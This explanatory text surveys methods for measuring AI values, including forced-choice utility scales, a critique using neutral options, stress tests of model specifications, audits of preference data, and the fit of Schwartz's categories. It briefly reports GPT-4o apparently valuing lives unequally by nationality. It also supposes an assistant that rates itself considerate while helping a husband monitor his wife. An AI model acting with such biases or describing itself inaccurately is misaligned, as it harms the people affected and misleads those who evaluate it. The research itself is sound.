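*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses forced choices to argue that large models have coherent value systems. The researchers described 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders because models may favour whichever option comes first.

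They then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale. Each outcome has an average utility μ, which represents how strongly the model prefers it, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. To predict how often a model will prefer outcome x to outcome y, the researchers divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d)$$

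The function Φ uses the bell curve to convert d into a probability. The probability is 50% when d is zero and approaches 100% as d increases.

The camera assistant's choices show how this tests for coherence. For simplicity, the denominator here is 1 for every pair. The assistant chose safety over privacy 60% of the time, a scale difference of 0.25, and privacy over convenience 90% of the time, a scale difference of 1.28. On a single scale, safety should then be 1.53 above convenience, and the assistant should choose safety over convenience about 94% of the time. It did so only 80% of the time, so this simple scale does not fit its choices very well.

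Mazeika and colleagues found that the scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This result is some evidence that the scale describes more than a habit of answering "A" or "B".

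In its most disturbing result, the team compared different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that the model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries but added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. When they removed the neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask about them.

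The objection is strong, though the two experiments differ. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly, so they could reply that the neutral answer is what a model has learned to say. But a model with no preference between two outcomes must still choose one when there is no neutral option. If some slight association with a country's name always breaks the tie in the same way, the model's choices will form a consistent ranking even though it has no real preference, so coherence alone is not enough to show that the preferences are real.

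Which test matters more depends on how the model is used. A charity using the model to advise on where to send money could allow it to rate two projects equally, so the test with a neutral option would be more relevant. If the software had to rank patients without ties, even a slight association could affect who was treated first.

### Specifications and preference data

Some developers publish a specification, a document that describes how they want a model to behave. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" and wants Claude to find good actions in situations that rules might fail to anticipate. A specification is direct evidence of intended values. It is better evidence than an advertisement if the developer uses it in training, because it then helps shape the product as well as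 its reputation.

The preference for judgment makes such a document harder to use as a standard. An inspector can easily check the norm "delete unnamed faces after one day". But if a specification requires the camera's assistant to be helpful and to care about other people's privacy, she cannot tell exactly what the assistant should say to the husband, because two sensible answers might give these values different weight.

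*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for weaknesses in model specifications. Researchers generated more than 300,000 situations in which a model had to put one value before another, and compared the responses of twelve models. Where the models disagreed strongly, responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. They also found contradictory principles, ambiguous passages, and passages too vague to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

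Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign of where a specification needs work, though it does not show which model is right. Models may also agree when a specification is unclear, since those trained on similar data could share a mistake. The study also found that different developers' models had systematically different priorities. Developers may have intended some of these priorities, but others may have emerged unintentionally in training.

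Preference data can help to tell these apart. People or programs compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those marked as better. An auditor can code the values in a sample of these pairs to see which values the raters rewarded. She needs to code the rejected answers too, for comparison. If privacy appeared in 12% of the preferred answers, that would be much stronger evidence that raters rewarded it if it appeared in only 3% of the rejected answers than if it also appeared in 12% of them.

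Such an audit could reveal that a company that promises privacy has mostly rewarded answers that give camera owners whatever they ask for. But a rater may have preferred an answer because it was shorter or had fewer mistakes, rather than for the values it expressed. The audit also covers only one stage of training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models develop similar preferences because they learn from overlapping text, before anyone rates their answers. To find out whether the preference data made a difference, the auditor would have to train two copies of a model on different ratings and compare their behaviour.

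### What the four sources measure

| Source | Strongest evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Values expressed in ordinary use | Labels depend on the question and on the model that assigns them |
| Questionnaires | Values a model ascribes to itself | Answers change with wording and predict behaviour poorly |
| Forced choices | Priorities when values conflict | The ranking depends on the situations and the options allowed |
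| Specifications and preference data | Values that developers intended or raters rewarded | The model may have learned something else |

None of these sources directly measures realised values. Conversations come closest, but a transcript in which Claude recommends "healthy boundaries" does not show whether the user followed the advice or was better off for it. Anthropic says it has not yet measured how differences in Claude's values affect users, and suggests interviewing them. Interviews with users would still miss people like the camera owner's wife, who is affected by the assistant's answer without talking to it.

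On van de Poel's account, an inspector could combine the sources. A specification and the training based on it can show that the developers designed the assistant for privacy, and tests of its answers can show whether it serves privacy as a result. On Klenk's account, she could set the specification aside and focus on what the assistant helps people do. A questionnaire would help little on either account, because an assistant can rate itself as considerate and still tell the husband how to set up the alert.

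When the sources disagree, it is often because they measure different things. A model may score low on power in a questionnaire, where the item describes someone who wants to give orders, but favour a response that people associate with power, perhaps because it gives confident advice. Averaging the two results would be a mistake. If the inspector is interested in advice, the response is better evidence than the questionnaire.

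### Whether human categories fit models

Schwartz's categories were designed to describe what people want from their lives, and a model has no obvious equivalent of pleasure or family tradition. Huang, Durmus and colleagues doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" means much. They found a counterpart for each of Schwartz's values in Claude's conversations, but also many epistemic values, such as logical coherence, that lists of human values mostly leave out. A coder using only Schwartz's list would have trouble classifying values that make up more than a fifth of the total.

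Other researchers have built categories from the models' own output. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Some of these resemble Schwartz's values. Models that scored high on social responsibility also tended to score high on benevolence (a correlation of 0.65), and those that scored high on risk-taking tended to score low on security (−0.78). Rationality correlated only weakly with each of Schwartz's values.

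This suggests that Schwartz's scheme misses something about models, but the evidence is inconclusive. The comparison depends on measuring Schwartz's values in models, which is difficult for the reasons already given. Rationality and thoroughness may also be qualities of good work rather than values of the model. App reviews raised the same doubt, since "helpful" could mean only that the software did its job.

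Tzeng and Dignum think that Schwartz's values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour, a problem that new categories would not solve, because the same value can support opposite actions. Out of concern for a community, one person can defend a polluting factory for the jobs it brings and another can oppose it for the environmental harm it does. Similarly, the camera's assistant might help the husband out of concern for his wife's safety or refuse out of concern for her freedom, and a coder could put both answers under benevolence. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to record what the assistant did and for whose sake, as well as the value.
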